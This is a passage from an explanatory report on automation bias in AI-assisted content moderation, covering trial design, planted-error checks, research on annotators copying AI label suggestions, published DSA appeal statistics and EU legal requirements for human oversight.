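The limit should apply to the *added gap*, which is how much more the wrongful removal rate rises in one group than in the other. Suppose the team sets it at 2.5 points. It would be safer to launch only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the added gap lies below this limit. Finding no significant gap is not enough, because a small trial will seldom detect one, even if the design is very biased. With 2,500 harmless posts per group in each half of the trial, the margin of error is about ±2.4 points, so even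 a design that adds no gap would pass only slightly more than half the time. With about 4,500, it would pass 80% of the time.

Checking the results repeatedly as data accumulates makes false alarms more likely. Five checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 14%. A site can accept that risk when deciding whether to pause a rollout, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. It should base any decision to expand the rollout on one analysis planned in advance.

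### Unaided posts and planted errors

After launch, a site that reviews 5,000 posts a day could withhold the AI's suggestion on a random 2%. The AI would still score these 100 posts in the background, so the team could compare its answers with the moderators'. If harmless posts from group B make up a fifth of the queue, collecting 2,500 unaided judgements of them would take about four months. That is soon enough to notice a slow drift but too late for a sudden fault. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025. A daily count of removals by group would be more likely to catch such a bug.

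Moderators' own reports are a poor substitute for these checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. They often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) surveyed reviewers at a machine learning conference. Of those who used language models, 76.2% said their reviews had improved, but such a survey cannot show whether they had.

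A team can directly measure how often moderators follow bad advice by planting errors. It takes old posts whose correct label is settled, attaches a wrong suggestion to each and mixes them into the queue. The software ignores moderators' decisions on these posts, so no user loses a post. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as a joke in dialect that the model misclassifies as a threat, because people catch obvious mistakes far more often than subtle ones. They should also be rare, perhaps 1% of the queue, or they will make the model seem less accurate than it is and moderators will learn to distrust it.

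With 100 planted errors per group, the team can estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often moderators follow them. At 50 planted errors a day, split evenly between two groups, this takes four days. Separate estimates for each of four moderators would take 16 days. Moderators should know that planted posts exist, even though this may make them a little more careful than usual.

### Labels made with a suggestion in view

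Moderators' decisions also become data used to test and train models, and AI suggestions can distort that data even when several people check every label. Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt with any of 20 themes, such as "family and friends" as a reason for a decision.

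Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted among the answer options. The researchers repeated the test of the plain list with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with conversations from Boston.

Suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78 or 79 with a list and 66 with highlighted labels, although those with suggestions also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. In the New York task, people felt they understood the work better and were more confident in their answers with every form of suggestion.

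The annotators' labels also moved much closer to GPT-4's. Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87% of them, and telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. All five chose 8% of the labels without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. This changed what a reader would conclude from the labels about the conversations. For example, unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who saw the plain list applied it to 19.

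Both models looked much better when the researchers scored them against labels from people who had seen their suggestions. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

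Part of that increase could be real, because the suggestions may have reminded annotators of labels that applied but were easy to overlook among 20 themes. The experiment had no expert labels to check this. A team that has only assisted labels cannot tell a helpful reminder from a mistake that annotators copied, and will score the model as correct in both cases. The annotators were crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, so trained moderators may follow suggestions less.

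Two common checks failed to reveal the shift. Each annotator answered two easy test questions, and the failure rate of 11.6% did not change significantly when annotators saw suggestions. Easy questions can detect inattention, but they don't test whether people resist a plausible mistake. Agreement between annotators, which teams often treat as a sign of good labels, rises when everyone sees the same suggestion.

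A similar calculation for groups A and B shows how this could hide bias. Suppose the team treats moderators' decisions as always right and counts how often the AI flags posts that moderators kept.

| Labels treated as correct | AI's apparent wrongful flag rate, A | AI's apparent wrongful flag rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0 points |
| Moderators without suggestions | 11.9% | 21.2% | 9.2 points |
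| Moderators with suggestions | 6.0% | 11.2% | 5.2 points |

Unaided moderators make the AI look worse than it is in both groups, but they preserve most of the gap between the groups. Assisted moderators hide almost half of that gap because they have already accepted many of the AI's wrongful flags in group B.

Test sets should therefore exclude assisted labels, even when the model being tested is a new one from another company. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama agreed with GPT-4's labels more than with people's (an F1 score of 0.62 against 0.44), so labels biased towards one model may inflate another's score. The 2% of posts that moderators judge unaided are a better source of test data. Moderators who have inherited the model's bias can still pass it on, however, so some labels should come from people who have never worked with the model.

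For each label, the site should record whether the moderator saw a suggestion, what it was and which version of the model made it. It can then train one model with the assisted labels and one without them, and compare the two on the clean test set. Throwing out all the assisted labels would waste a lot of human work, including the moderators' corrections.

### Warning signs

Four changes in the site's routine records can each be a sign that moderators have started to follow the model too closely, though each can also have a harmless cause.

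| Sign | Likely cause | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall towards zero | Automation bias, or a screen that makes overriding more work | The model has improved | Planted errors: do moderators still reject them? |
| Decisions get faster | Moderators have stopped reading closely, or the queue is too long | Practice, or easier posts | Compare times on unaided posts of the same kind |
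| Appeals succeed more often for one group | More wrongful removals in that group | Its members appeal only when they have a strong case | Relabel a random sample of its removed posts, appealed or not |
| Unaided judgements drift towards the model's | Inherited bias | New guidance, or a model retrained on the moderators' own decisions | Have moderators who never use the AI judge the same posts |

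The figures can also shift because the site changes how it measures them. Meta reported that nudity on Instagram appeared to increase from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after it changed its reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples. It also said it would start using AI tools in these measurements. Relabelling the same old posts every few months, without AI, would help a site distinguish changes in its posts from changes in its labelling.

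### What published reversal rates reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions and requires large platforms to publish the outcomes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed internally. The rates vary widely between platforms. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated from platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 that TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it ruled on, Snapchat in 11.8% and YouTube in 9.6%.

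These reversal rates don't measure how often the first decisions were wrong. TikTok says later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to the trade site Global Dating Insights. Both that figure and its reversal rate could be true. If 24 of 1,000 removals are wrong and 52 users appeal, including all 24 whose posts were wrongly removed, TikTok would reverse 46% of the appeals even though 97.6% of its removals were right. A low reversal rate is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the first decisions were good or that the people reviewing appeals defer to them.

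An error rate also depends on its denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook is a mistake. Earlier in the year, Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure is much lower mainly because it counts all content, most of which is never at risk of removal.

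Independent reviewers disagree with platforms more often, at least about the cases that reach them. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes outside court, overturned 59% of platforms' decisions when it could see the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed in 70% of cases where a platform had left up a post reported as hate speech, and in 45% of cases where a platform had removed one. A site that counts only appeals by people whose posts it removed would learn nothing about the posts it wrongly left up.

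In a further 7,378 cases (72% of its decisions), the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. Such defaults are probably much of the reason that 85.5% of the out-of-court decisions in Maynard's data went against the platform. None of these figures breaks down wrongful removals by users' dialect or ethnic group, so a site has to collect that evidence itself.

### What the law requires

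As of December 2026, EU law requires human involvement in handling complaints, but it does not require a person to make the first decision about every post. Under Article 20(6) of the DSA, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. The article does not require platforms to hide the AI's original suggestion from the person reviewing the complaint. A reviewer who simply confirms that suggestion might satisfy the rule's wording without giving the user a fresh judgement. A site that wants appeals to correct its model's bias should therefore hide the suggestion until the reviewer has decided.

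Platforms seem to find even the existing duty hard to meet. KPMG compared audits under the DSA and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on the content moderation duties, especially the article on complaints. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaks the rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

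The EU AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, but that provision does not cover ordinary content moderation. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, and to disregard or override it. The list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation, although the Commission can extend the list. Under the amending law published on EUR-Lex, the duty applies to listed uses only from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products only from 2 August 2028.

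Awareness would be a weak protection, since warnings about AI error reduced mistakes only modestly in Vicente and Matute's experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation that uses a system controls much of that context, including how long its moderators have for each post and whether an override takes extra clicks.

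Article 4 of the AI Act does apply to moderation. It requires organisations that use AI to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the people they use it on. For a moderation team, that could reasonably include telling moderators which groups' posts the model misjudges, though the article does not require any particular level of knowledge. The Act also lets organisations process sensitive data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but according to the text on EUR-Lex, this permission does not oblige them to look.

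The digital rights group EFF asks for more in eight recommendations it published in 2026. Six concern companies, which should:

- use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them;
- disclose when and how they use it in decisions;
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data, for marginalised communities and in conflict zones;
- let users appeal and add context, with a human moderator deciding promptly;
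- assess how their decisions affect human rights and publish the results;
- hold outside vendors to the same standards.

The other two ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even in effect, and not to dictate platforms' design choices in order to favour or suppress particular speech.

As an example of the harm, EFF cites leaked documents reporting that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". EFF does not say whether this is a share of all nonviolent Arabic posts or of the posts the systems deleted, which would be a very different finding.

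The recommendations are stricter than the DSA on appeals, because a human must decide each appeal instead of only supervising the process. The recommendation on bias is for companies to audit the automated system, but a site could do that thoroughly without learning what happens once moderators see the system's suggestions. In the example with groups A and B, an audit of the AI alone would show a 10-point gap in wrongful removals, regardless of the gap that remained after moderators reviewed the posts.
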